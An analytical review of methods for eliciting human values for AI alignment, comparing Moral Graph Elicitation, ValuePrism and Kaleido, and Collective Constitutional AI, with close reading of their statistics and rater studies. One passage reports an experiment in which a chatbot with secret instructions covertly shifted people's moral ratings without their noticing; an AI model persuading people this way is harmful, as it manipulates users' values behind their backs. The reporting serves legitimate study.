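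PageRank gives every card a small fixed share and distributes the rest along the links. A setting called damping controls the split. The paper does not give its value, but 0.85 is usual. The fixed share is then 0.15 divided among three cards, or 0.05 each. D has no outgoing link, so the standard approach is to spread its score evenly over all three cards. This gives three equations, in which each letter stands for that card's score:

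B = 0.05 + 0.85 × (D/3)

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (B + D/3)

D = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A + D/3)

A computer can solve them by starting with equal scores and applying the equations repeatedly until the numbers settle:

| | B | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one round | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| After two rounds | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Final | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

After one round, A and D are still tied. D then scores higher because its link comes from A, which has support, while A's link comes from B, which has none. The people who preferred A to B therefore also raised D's score.

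The Meaning Alignment Institute's plan uses an example to defend passing support from one value to the next. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Since Alice regards Betty as wise on this subject, it may be reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. But Alice has only said that Betty's value improves on hers. She might read Carla's and think it much worse. The institute recognised a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy, and proposed a setting for how far up such a chain a developer may go.

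The effect can be large. Suppose people judge A wiser than three different cards instead of one, and still judge D wiser only than A. D, with one link in its favour, then beats A, with three, by 0.38 to 0.34. If eight of 15 voters created the link from A to D, one of them changing their mind would have removed it and made A the winner.

Klingefjord and colleagues want this effect because it can help a value that few people hold at first. They cite a card called "Informed Autonomy", which was the most common result (22%) in 60 conversations where participants said they had had or considered an abortion. As more votes came in, the card rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This fits their hope that the method can bring out the views of people with relevant experience, though it concerns only one card on one topic.

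To train a model, developers could identify the context at each point in a conversation, look up the highest-ranked card for it, and have people or another model rate possible answers against the card's list. If a user who had asked for advice began to panic, the context would change and a different card could apply.

### Where GPT-4 shapes the result

In MGE, people supply the starting material and cast the votes, but a language model carries out much of the process in between. The paper specifies GPT-4 for the interviews and stories, and attributes the other steps to prompts or a language model.

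| Step | What the model does | What participants can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | Chooses the questions and restates the answers | Correct it during the chat |
| Drafting cards | Writes the title, instruction and list | Ask for changes |
| Merging duplicates | Decides whether a new card matches an existing one | Say how well the existing card represents them |
| Naming contexts | Writes the label that limits where a link applies | See the label when voting |
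| Proposing links | Selects pairs of cards that people might rank | Vote only on the pairs they receive |
| Writing stories | Makes the case that the change was a gain in wisdom | Answer yes, no or not sure |

Through merging, wording that GPT-4 drafted for an early participant can end up representing several later ones. Before showing a participant a newly drafted card, the software searches for similar cards, comparing only their lists, and then uses a prompt to check whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees that card instead. About 97% of participants arrived at a card, so each of the 85 final cards represents nearly six people on average.

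Participants have the least control over which links they vote on. The 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs. Most of these probably make poor comparisons, but participants can vote only on links the model proposes. If two cards have no link, participants may have seen no difference in wisdom between them, or the model may never have proposed one.

The Meaning Alignment Institute warned in its plan that the chatbot could "lead the witness" by inspiring cards that don't represent a person's true position, or even by planting values that serve whoever runs the system. The paper also lists bias in GPT-4's stories as a limitation and calls for more research on how far a convincing story can sway voters.

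An experiment from Hong Kong gives some reason for concern. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with chatbots. One chatbot had secret instructions to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average among the 26 people with data for that condition rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests they did not notice the persuasion.

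The experiment by Teng and colleagues does not establish whether MGE's interviews changed people's values. MGE's chatbot had no instructions to persuade anyone, and the experiment's neutral chatbot, which left ratings unchanged, talked about subjects other than morality. The experiment did not test the case closest to MGE, in which a chatbot discusses someone's moral views without trying to change them.

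In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that store values as plain text. They argue that after a long conversation with an AI system, it becomes hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they simply accepted. They present MGE as a better approach, but their objection also applies to it, since each card comes from such a conversation. Elicited values therefore contain some machine content, but they differ from generated values in that a person supplied the material and had a chance to reject the draft.

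The card format does not require a person's input. In 2024 Edelman and Klingefjord released the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of an open Meta model that marks which values inspired each part of its answers. They trained it on synthetic conversations, for which a language model worked out what would be wise to attend to in each situation. The resulting values look like the contents of values cards, but they come from a language model rather than from people.

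### Voting on written statements

Another way to involve the public is to let people write the rules and vote on them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges possible answers against a written list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public.

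The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who had heard of generative AI and used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before they could add any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training on principles could not achieve, which left 275 statements.

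They chose among these using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, it estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two probabilities. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. If 90% of each group accepts a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If everyone in the larger group accepts a statement but only 70% of the smaller group does, it scores 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.70. Both statements have 90% support overall, but the cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would have made the list.

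The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is broadly fair, although the measure protects the smaller group more than a simple count would. It offers little protection to a minority that the software has not identified as a group. If 5% of each group reject a statement for religious reasons, the statement still scores 0.90.

No language model wrote the principles, but the researchers made many of the decisions that MGE leaves to GPT-4. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They set the cut-off to give the public's list 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two lists overlapped, and the public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

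Huang and colleagues also trained a model on the public's principles, which the MGE trial did not do. The model did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's list in tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. They had no direct measure of whether it followed the public's principles.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that many of the public's statements, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", are too vague to guide a model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the list also leaves the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Values cards are more specific, and the links between them at least partly address such conflicts. But participants in MGE vote on a story and two cards that GPT-4 wrote, while participants in Collective Constitutional AI usually vote on something close to another participant's own words.

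## What does each method record and leave out?

For the lie that protects a friend's feelings, Sorensen and colleagues give the entry "Honesty: opposes". The explanation is that for someone who values honesty, "it may be better to tell the truth even if it hurts feelings". The three honesty cards in the paper by Klingefjord and colleagues go into more detail:

- Epistemic Humility: the person qualifies their statements to match the evidence. They attend to doubts about how they reached a claim and to the line between fact and speculation.
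- Honest Exchange: the person notices how others could misread their words. They attend to precise phrasing, to details that do justice to the topic, and to openings for the other person to share what they know.
- Embodied Authenticity: the person speaks in a way that feels true to themselves, even when it is hard. They attend to sensations of openness or constriction in the body, and to feeling settled when their words match their truth.

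These cards are probably illustrations of the format. The paper does not attribute them to any participant, and they are written in the first person, whereas the trial's published cards are written as instructions to ChatGPT.

### What a model could do with "honesty"

Suppose the friend has written a dull novel, and a user asks a chatbot what to tell her. Using the ValuePrism entry, the chatbot can point out that praising the book would be dishonest and weigh this against the friend's well-being, but the entry contains no guidance on how to be honest. Using Epistemic Humility, the chatbot could suggest that the user admit to having read the book only once. Using Honest Exchange, it could suggest naming the chapters that drag and asking what the friend was trying to do in them. Embodied Authenticity is harder to use because a chatbot has no body, so at best it could ask the user how the words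 feel.

A user could follow any of the three cards and still not know whether to lie, though. One who follows Epistemic Humility might even conclude that their doubts about the novel are too weak to mention. The ValuePrism entry describes honesty only vaguely, but it makes clear which side honesty supports. The entry suits a developer who wants a chatbot to warn users what they would give up by making a choice. For grading the wording of replies, a card is more suitable.

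The two projects also differ on when two people share a value. Klingefjord and colleagues merge two cards only if people following either list would attend to exactly the same things. ValuePrism treats values as shared if they are named with the same word. GPT-4 also listed honesty in favour of declaring one's full income to the tax agency, because doing so gives an accurate picture of one's finances. The dataset does not record whether this is the same honesty that counts against the lie.

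### Point by point

| | ValuePrism and Kaleido | Moral Graph Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A word or short phrase with a brief explanation | A card with a title, an instruction and a list of things to attend to |
| Context | One specific action | A short label, such as "When advising someone in distress" |
| Direction | Supports the action, opposes it, or either | One card is wiser than another |
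| Weight | Kaleido's relevance score | PageRank score |
| Rights and duties | Separate categories | No separate categories |
| Traceable to a person | No | Yes, through the interview |
| Situations | 31,000 | 3 |

A value has a valence only in relation to an action. The girl in the abortion prompt asks what she should do, so someone would have to turn her question into an action, such as "having an abortion" or "advising a girl to have an abortion", before using ValuePrism's format. The same value might support one of these actions and oppose the other. A wiser-than link compares two values but doesn't show what either implies for a particular action.

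The missing categories, rights and duties, matter most when someone makes a claim on another's behalf. The participant in the published abortion interview said that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and cited the commandment not to kill. In ValuePrism's terms, these are a right to life and a duty not to kill, and they would bind the girl regardless of what she cherished. The interview instead produced "Religious Adherence", a card about helping users follow their own religion. A card can include concern for others if the participant cherishes it, but the format cannot show that a claim holds whether or not anyone cherishes it.

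ValuePrism covers rights broadly. Sorensen and colleagues drew 41 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found a match in the dataset for all but one, though some matches are loose. For example, they matched the right to an international order in which everyone's rights can be realised with "the right to freedom". The dataset has less information about whom a duty is owed to. GPT-4 labelled each duty "perfect" if it was owed to someone in particular, like the duty not to plagiarise a person's work, or "imperfect" if it was not, like the duty to give to the poor, but the team dropped these labels from the final data.

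Traceability lets readers check a disputed entry. Anyone who doubts that "Religious Adherence" should apply to users of every faith can read the interview and find that the participant said it should not. A ValuePrism entry can be traced only as far as GPT-4, which generated the value from a situation that an anonymous visitor to Delphi supplied.

### Are one-word values too thin to guide behaviour?

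Klingefjord and colleagues complain that many theorists sum up values in single words such as "freedom" or "authenticity", which "aren't very informative". They do not mention ValuePrism, but most of its entries have titles of this kind. In their example, which uses the abortion prompt, "freedom" might be the value behind a pro-choice answer, and "tradition" the value behind advice to obey a religious leader. They obtained more specific criteria from participants in the trial. One was whether ChatGPT can encourage the girl to make her own choice "without imposing any other agenda". Another was whether it can help her find more experienced people in her life who could give her perspective. A rater could check a reply against either criterion. "Freedom" is harder to apply, since someone could argue that a reply that lists clinics and a reply that declines to give advice both respect it.

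Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values". They classed 66% of the papers as giving "thin" accounts, which treat values as inputs to a calculation, and 3% as giving "thick" ones, which describe values in their social setting. The thin and thick figures are rough because the reviewers agreed on that classification only 52.8% of the time. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human feedback, so it leans towards research that treats preferences as values.

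By this social standard, values cards are fairly thin too. "Religious Adherence" omits the participant's time at college, the pregnancy they thought they had, and how their faith later changed. Klingefjord and colleagues could hardly have kept such details in a card meant for millions of users, but the details explain why the participant held the value.

Each ValuePrism entry has a title and an explanation tied to the situation, and some explanations are quite specific. GPT-4 listed empathy as a reason against giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf, explaining that thinking about the students' needs might lead the donor to reconsider. Kaleido's scores also shift with context, as they did when the team added details to "Leticia kisses Marco". Using the title, explanation and scores together gives a developer much more information than the word "empathy" alone.

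But the explanations are uneven in quality. The one for honesty in the case of the lie mostly restates what honesty means. Kaleido's explanations also contradict its labels in at least two of the ten randomly chosen outputs that Sorensen and colleagues published. For honking ten times at a driver who cuts in, Kaleido labelled respect for others as a reason against honking, but its explanation described honking as a way of showing respect. For gambling with one's boss, it labelled loyalty as a reason against and then explained that gambling might show loyalty. A chatbot that relied on these entries could not determine whether the label or the explanation was right.

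Edelman and colleagues make a stronger version of the complaint, which better explanations would not answer. They argue that plain text of any length lacks structure because it does not specify how values relate to one another. Integrity, for example, may require both honesty and courage. ValuePrism has no links between its entries. Sorensen and colleagues did count which values tend to appear together, such as deterrence and rehabilitation. The counts show that the two often arise in the same situations, but not how they fit together or which should take priority when they conflict.

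This objection supports the moral graph more than the values card. A card is also plain text, and a model still has to interpret a phrase like "signs of genuine curiosity". The structure comes from the links between cards, and most pairs of cards aren't linked.

There is little direct evidence that the extra detail improves a model's behaviour. In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, one of them played a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin. GPT-4 chose a card for each turn of the conversation and replied according to the card's list. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 picked the most relevant principle from its written constitution at each turn. When the parent felt overwhelmed, Claude picked a principle about encouraging "life, liberty, and personal security", which is less useful than a list of things to look for in a distressed parent. But this was a single conversation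 run by the method's inventors, with a different model for each method, and it did not test values with explanations like those in ValuePrism.

Participants in the trial also saw cards written for their own prompt mixed with cards written for the other two, and selected those they thought wise to apply. They chose cards from their own prompt 38.2% of the time and cards from the other prompts 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are less specific than they look, since precise guidance for a parent should be less useful to someone asking about the weapons at a riot. The software had also picked cards that resembled the participant's own value, which would have narrowed any difference.

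The complaint therefore holds for bare labels, but only partly for ValuePrism's full entries. Even a good explanation only gives a reason for or against one action, while the cards are meant to guide what a model looks for in the next conversation.

### What to do when values conflict

Sorensen and colleagues told GPT-4 to include values that oppose each other, and the dataset leaves them side by side. Klingefjord and colleagues think that most conflicts disappear on closer inspection, and describe four ways in which their process deals with them:

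1. One side's "value" turns out to be a slogan, and the value that led the person to adopt it may not conflict with anything.
2. The two values belong to different contexts.
3. People find a third value that balances the first two, and both sides accept it as wiser.
4. If none of this works, the graph makes no recommendation between the two values, and the model has to use its own discretion. The team reports that this happened about 4% of the time.

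#### The case for leaving conflicts visible

Values can conflict within one person, not only between people. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call this internal pluralism. Their example is a trolley problem with one's mother on one track and 1,000 people on the other. Someone who wants both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family may have no answer they endorse. If a researcher forces them to choose, they may pick arbitrarily, and the data will show a clear preference that the person does not have.

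Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict from indifference, such as when a trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A person might be undecided in both cases, but for opposite reasons. Letting simulated people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when they did not specify whether they were conflicted or indifferent. The finding concerns comparisons between pairs of options rather than lists of values.

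*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment in which real participants chose between values in particular scenarios, with the options sometimes reordered. Some participants flipped their choice when the order changed. Of the 1,144 people who flipped on some pairs and chose consistently on others, 67% took longer over the pairs they flipped, and the average difference was nine seconds. The paper treats a flip as a sign of near-indifference between the two values. The extra time suggests that many of them found the choice difficult, since people who don't care usually answer quickly. Confusing wording could also have slowed them down.

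ValuePrism's format can represent this state of mind because it can record that honesty opposes the lie and friendship supports it, without deciding between them. MGE can represent it only in part. Participants can answer "not sure" about a story, but the graph does not record whether they felt torn, saw no difference, or found the story unconvincing.

A model that always looks for opposing values may invent a defence of something indefensible, a danger Sorensen and colleagues compare to false balance in news reporting. To check for this, they wrote ten plainly bad actions, such as genocide and neglecting one's child, and ten plainly good ones, such as making a friend smile. Kaleido produced nothing in favour of the bad actions and nothing against the good ones. They call this limited evidence, and Kaleido can go wrong in less extreme cases. It listed compassion and gratitude as reasons in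 favour of high-fiving someone because their dog has died.

#### The case for resolving them

The best argument for the other approach is that people often feel torn because they have described their options too crudely. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) formalizes this argument. Suppose an agent cares about two values and must choose between two options, each better on a different value. The usual way to decide is to give each value a weight, but the agent may not know the right weights or may think none exist. The agent can instead examine the options more closely and divide them into more specific versions, one of which may be better on both values.

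Here is how that could work for the lie, with invented scores out of ten:

| What to tell the friend | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| The lie | 2 | 7 |
| The truth, without specifying how | 8 | 4 |
| The truth, told bluntly | 7 | 0 |
| The truth, told tactfully | 9 | 8 |

In the first two rows, the choice depends on how much honesty matters compared with kindness. Once the agent distinguishes a blunt version of the truth from a tactful one, it no longer needs to weigh the two values against each other, because the tactful version beats the lie on both. The paper proves that closer examination has a probability above zero of revealing such an option, unless the agent is already certain that none exists. This doesn't imply that most dilemmas will be resolved this way.

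Whether a better option exists depends largely on the question. In MGE, participants say what ChatGPT should consider when it replies to the girl. The reply can mention her faith, her circumstances and the people she trusts, so opponents and supporters of abortion may well agree on a good one. ValuePrism describes the act itself. A pregnancy either continues or ends, and no wording can reconcile the two outcomes. Agreement about the reply helps a developer decide how a chatbot should behave, but it does not show that the conflict over abortion was illusory.

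MGE can also reach agreement by dropping one side's claim. The participant who called abortion murder ended up with a card titled "Religious Adherence". In the graph, the winning card in that branch is "Faith-anchored personal growth", which would have ChatGPT consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see each step as a move away from ideology. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child could fairly object that their central claim has disappeared, and that an appeal to the girl's conscience comes close to the position they were arguing against. The 4% figure leaves out such losses because it counts only the conflicts that remained after the interviews had turned people's opening statements into cards.

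A developer could use both approaches by looking for a balancing value and keeping a record of the original conflict. If the balance fails in a new case, the model would still have the information that two things people care about conflict.

### Who chose the situations?

Every value in either collection was prompted by a situation that somebody chose. Volunteers chose ValuePrism's situations by typing English phrases into the Delphi demo between 2021 and 2023. The largest group of entries consists of 732 variants of stealing bread, and the next largest, about giving to charity, has 81. The bread entries make up only 2.4% of the dataset, so they distort it less than their rank suggests.

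The form of the situations is a more serious limitation. Delphi judged actions, so its users typed actions, usually in a few words, such as "Tipping to your landlord". A user who asks a chatbot about a problem with a landlord would normally explain what had happened, and the explanation might change which values matter. Most of the published examples also concern what a person should do, whereas a developer needs to know how a chatbot should respond.

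MGE's three prompts fit that purpose better, since they are questions a user might ask ChatGPT. But the researchers chose all three to be divisive, which makes sense for testing whether people can agree on difficult subjects. The graph is a poor guide to subjects the prompts do not raise, such as animal welfare or the duties of an employer, because participants had little reason to mention them.

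*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* reports that people don't rank their values in a fixed order. Even when participants chose consistently, a single ranking could not explain their choices, which depended on the scenario. For example, someone may put honesty before kindness when discussing a novel but put kindness first at a deathbed. If the order were fixed, three prompts might be enough, because researchers could learn it from a few cases and apply it everywhere.

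Interviewing people about many more situations would be expensive. The trial used 500 people for three prompts, or about 167 per prompt. At that rate, covering ValuePrism's 31,000 situations would take more than five million participants, each spending about 15 minutes. A public process therefore has to choose a limited set of situations, and whoever chooses them influences which values can come up.

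A model can make the selection instead. For each generated dilemma, *DailyDilemmas* generates two more stories, one about the bad consequences of acting and one about those of not acting. The method then identifies everyone affected in each story and the values at stake for them. This is a sensible way to find people the original description leaves out, such as the other writers in the friend's workshop who would hear the false praise. But the model generates both the events and the list of people affected, so a group it tends to omit may be missing from the situations as well as the values.

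Some concerns are about the pattern across many cases, so they will not appear however researchers choose the situations. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who wants an automated system not to harm protected groups disproportionately. Whether a particular decision is acceptable then depends on the system's other decisions. Similarly, a person may want a chatbot to treat Christian and Muslim users alike, and no single conversation can show whether it does. ValuePrism might list fairness for each situation, and an MGE participant might describe it on a card, but both methods cover only one case at a time. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly for their priorities about the system as a whole, then using these to interpret their answers about individual cases.

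## Did people accept the machine-generated values?

Sorensen and colleagues ran four studies in which people judged ValuePrism or Kaleido. Much of the difference between the results comes from how the questions were worded.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | What they had to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality check | Three crowdworkers per situation | GPT-4's entries for about 3,000 situations, a tenth of the dataset | Whether each entry is relevant, sensible and reasonable, and whether its valence is correct |
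| Agreement survey | About 612 people in the United States | 683 of GPT-4's entries, for 100 situations | Whether they personally agree with each entry |
| Comparison with GPT-4 | Two crowdworkers per pair of lists | Lists for 200 situations | Which list is more correct, which is more complete, and which they prefer |
| Component check | Three crowdworkers per entry, for each of six models | About 700 entries, for 100 situations | Whether the entry is relevant, its explanation good and its valence correct |

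### The quality check

The crowdworkers, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, Mechanical Turk, saw a situation and everything GPT-4 had listed for it. They were told to approve an entry they disagreed with if someone else could find it reasonable. A person who would lie to protect a friend's feelings should therefore still accept honesty as a reason against the lie.

All three raters approved 91% of the entries, and all three accepted 87% of the valence labels. Across individual ratings, the approval rates were 97% for entries and 95% for labels. Requiring three approvals is a fairly strict rule, and most of GPT-4's entries clearly made sense.

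But the standard for approval was low, because most values could seem reasonable to somebody. The team also reassured raters in the instructions that they might find no bad entries. It did not mix in deliberately wrong entries, such as economic well-being as a value for the lie, so nobody knows how many of those the raters would have approved.

Raters could also tick a box to report a missing value, right or duty, and describe it in a few words. They did so 0.35% of the time. The paper does not specify what this is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the roughly 9,000 forms that three raters per situation would fill in, raters made about 30 suggestions.

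The team infers that raters found it hard to think of anything GPT-4 had missed. That may be true, but the form gave them little reason to try. An average situation has seven entries with two questions each, so a rater already had about 14 questions to answer and could finish fastest by leaving the optional box for missing entries empty.

### Why agreement can look like chance

The raters' agreement score was surprisingly low. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for valence. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The formula is:

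κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match if raters answered at random with the same proportions of "yes" and "no". When 97% of ratings are "yes", Pₑ is 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2%, so even perfect agreement is only 5.8 percentage points above chance. A kappa of 0.04 then means that about 94.4% of pairs matched. If half the ratings had been "yes" and half "no", the same 94.4% would have given a kappa of 0.89.

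In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators gave all 202 rewritten scenarios the same mark for specificity. They agreed perfectly, but kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero in that case.

Sorensen's team is therefore right that a low kappa is compatible with high approval. Still, the score reveals a limitation in that two raters hardly ever objected to the same entry. A hundred entries received 300 ratings, of which about nine were "no". About 91 entries drew no objections, so the nine objections must have fallen on about nine different entries, allowing for rounding. This is close to what would happen if each rater rejected 3% of entries at random, because all three raters would then approve an entry about 91% of the time (0.97³).

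The ratings show that people approve of nearly everything in ValuePrism, but they are a poor guide to which entries are faulty. A developer who wanted to clean up the dataset would have to collect new ratings, using more raters or a more demanding question.

### Asking people what they think themselves

The team ran the agreement survey to find out whose values GPT-4 had produced. Earlier research had found that language models were biased against marginalised groups, so the team recruited through CloudResearch, a service that can target people by demographic group. The paper reports 613 participants in its main text and 612 in its appendix. Participants gave about 31,000 ratings, or roughly 45 per entry.

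Participants judged whether each claim, as GPT-4 had worded it, matched their own values. On average they agreed 81% of the time. Everyone asked agreed that encouraging people to prevent theft can promote personal responsibility. Only 24% agreed that Somali pirates who ransom a ship to feed their families are pursuing justice, and 8% agreed that gratitude might be a reason to tip one's landlord.

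A value that 8% of people hold may still belong in a collection of plural values. But ValuePrism does not record how many people hold each value, so the duty to tip a landlord appears in the same format as claims that everybody accepts. A developer who trained a chatbot on the dataset could not tell them apart.

GPT-4's cautious wording also makes some answers hard to interpret. One claim begins "Some may argue that individuals should earn what they receive". A participant could agree that some people argue this and still reject the argument. The average of 81% may therefore include people who agreed only that a view exists.

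### From 0.35% to 30%

After rating the entries for a situation, participants saw the whole list again and were asked, with a text box for answers, whether they had a perspective that the claims did not represent. They reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, about 86 times the rate in the quality check.

The quality check and the survey probably got different results mainly because they asked different questions. The quality check asked whether a value could matter to someone, while the survey asked whether the participant's own view was there. A person can find every value on a list reasonable without finding their own view among them. The survey also showed its question on a separate screen and drew its participants from a deliberately varied group. The team did not test these differences separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

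However, the 30% includes many answers that don't identify a missing value. The researchers sorted the answers by hand according to whether they had any content. Many of those counted as missing perspectives said only "Yes". Others, such as "do what is correct" and "Take care of orphan is not wrong", did not fit the categories of values, rights and duties. The researchers acknowledge this as a weakness of the framework, because people don't always think about a situation in those categories.

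The paper does not report how many answers named a specific value that GPT-4 had left out, which would have been more useful than either percentage. Both groups had just read GPT-4's list, so neither 0.35% nor 30% includes concerns that the list had kept them from thinking of. The two figures therefore can't be treated as lower and upper limits on how often something is missing.

### Do different groups agree?

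The team compared participants by eight characteristics, including age, race, religion and political orientation. They ran 32 statistical tests, and two gave p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective, and straight people were less likely. With 32 tests, one or two such results would be expected by chance alone. The team therefore applied a standard correction for multiple tests, and neither result remained significant.

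Finding no difference between the groups does not show that they agree, because some of the samples may have been too small to detect one. The published breakdowns cover at most 468 of the participants, including 228 Christians, seven Jews, seven Buddhists, three Hindus and two Muslims. Two people are too few to determine how well GPT-4 represents Muslims.

The 35 bisexual participants reported a missing perspective 57% of the time, compared with 29% for the 390 straight participants. This is one of the widest gaps among dozens of subgroups, so it could be due to chance, but it is worth testing in a larger study.

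The tests also compared each group's average across all the entries it rated. Two groups can have the same average while disagreeing about which entries to reject. Participants who described themselves as liberal agreed with 82.6% of entries and conservatives with 80.0%, but the paper's examples include some sharp splits:

| Action | Claim | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
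| Redistributing rich people's land to poor people | This may lead to more efficient land use | 11 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Giving people things for free | Some may argue that people should earn what they receive | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
| Aiding a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 | One has a duty to protect life, even a fugitive's | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Hugging someone | Social norms may call for it | 13 of 22 | 13 of 13 |

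Liberals agreed more with some of these claims and conservatives with others, so the differences partly cancel out in the averages. But the examples are weak evidence of real disagreement, because the team chose the widest gaps from 683 entries. If the 17 answers about land had been distributed at random among the respondents, there would have been about a 3% chance that all three conservatives disagreed. Among hundreds of claims, a few such splits would appear even if the two groups held the same views.

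To find out whether the groups really differ, researchers would need many more people from each group to rate the same claims. They would also need people from other countries, since all the participants lived in the United States, where CloudResearch operates. The team hoped to extend the study abroad.

### Kaleido's lists against GPT-4's

In the comparison with GPT-4, crowdworkers saw two lists side by side, without explanations or valences. Two people judged each of the 200 situations, giving 400 judgments per system. The table shows how often each version of Kaleido beat GPT-4, so 50% would be a tie.

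| System | Average entries | Preferred overall | More complete | More correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion parameters | 8.3 | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| 3 billion, default settings | 8.2 | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| 3 billion, looser settings | 11.1 | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 billion, stricter settings | 5.0 | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% |
| 3 billion, no relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9% | 81.4% | 64.3% |
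| 60 million parameters | 8.5 | 32.0% | 53.0% | 37.1% |

GPT-4's own lists averaged 7.0 entries. With 400 judgments, the margin of error is at least about five percentage points. The largest version's lead in overall preference is therefore real but modest, and the default version's lead is barely large enough to rule out chance.

The team notes that raters tended to favour longer lists, as earlier research had also found. The clearest example is the version without a relevance filter, which keeps entries that Kaleido scored as irrelevant and so should make more mistakes. Yet when raters compared each version's lists with GPT-4's for correctness, the unfiltered version did better than the default. Raters seem to have given credit for length even when asked about accuracy.

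Raters considered more than length. The smallest version wrote longer lists than GPT-4 but did much worse on correctness and overall preference. Raters also liked the unfiltered lists less overall than the default ones, so they noticed some of the extra clutter.

Raters agreed with one another most often about completeness, where 67% of pairs of judgments matched, compared with 57% for overall preference and 46% for correctness. This is consistent with many of them judging completeness partly by counting entries. Even if they were right that Kaleido's list is more complete than GPT-4's, that would not show that it is complete. Kaleido learned from GPT-4, so both lists may lack the same concern, and a rater comparing them would see no difference on that point.

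The component check tested the explanations and valence labels separately. Raters approved 92.6% of the explanations and 92.0% of the valence labels from the default-sized model, compared with 94.7% and 93.1% for GPT-4. The smallest model scored 75.9% and 72.3%, so these raters could also tell a weak model from a strong one.

### Relevance scores and people's judgments

Kaleido's relevance score matched people's views only weakly. The team collected 18 judgments on each of about 700 entries and compared the score with the share of people who called each entry relevant. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match, and were very unlikely to be due to chance. The default model's correlation was 0.30, so its score accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's answers.

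Larger models did not do better. The 11-billion-parameter version had the lowest correlation, and the team suspects it was overconfident, giving scores too close to zero or one.

The design of the test partly explains the weak result. All the entries came from ValuePrism, so GPT-4 had already judged them relevant. The raters' agreement figures imply that about 94% of their answers were also "relevant", which left little variation for a score to predict. Adding obviously irrelevant entries, such as punctuality as a value for cooking a dinner that only the cook likes, would probably have raised the correlation.

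Kaleido may therefore be good at separating relevant values from irrelevant ones. The test is more informative about how well it ranks values that are all plausible, and among those its relevance score predicts people's judgments poorly. This is a problem for the formula that weights values by relevance to reach a verdict. If Kaleido scores honesty at 0.9 and the friend's well-being at 0.8, the difference is weak evidence of which one more people would consider relevant.

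### Two checks without outside raters

The researchers judged two further tests themselves. In one, a check for false balance, Kaleido produced nothing in favour of ten bad actions or against ten good ones. But the team had worded many of the bad actions to rule out any defence, for example "Killing someone without cause" and "Breaking a promise without a good reason". An action that might have a defence, such as breaking a promise, would have been a harder test. With only twenty cases, a perfect result is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, even if the cases were typical.

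The other was the comparison with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For each right, software picked out the 20 closest entries in ValuePrism, and the researchers looked through these by hand. They found matches for 40 of the 41 rights, which they reported as 97.5%.

The only article the researchers could not match was the right to be free from arbitrary interference with one's privacy, family, home or correspondence, and from attacks on one's honour and reputation. ValuePrism does contain a right to privacy, however. The paper's appendix lists a "Right to privacy" among GPT-4's entries for declaring one's full income to the tax agency, and the same right appears in a sample of Kaleido's training data for the situation "Letting ai take over". The article covers many things at once, which is probably why the software did not rank this right among the 20 closest values and the researchers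 never saw it.

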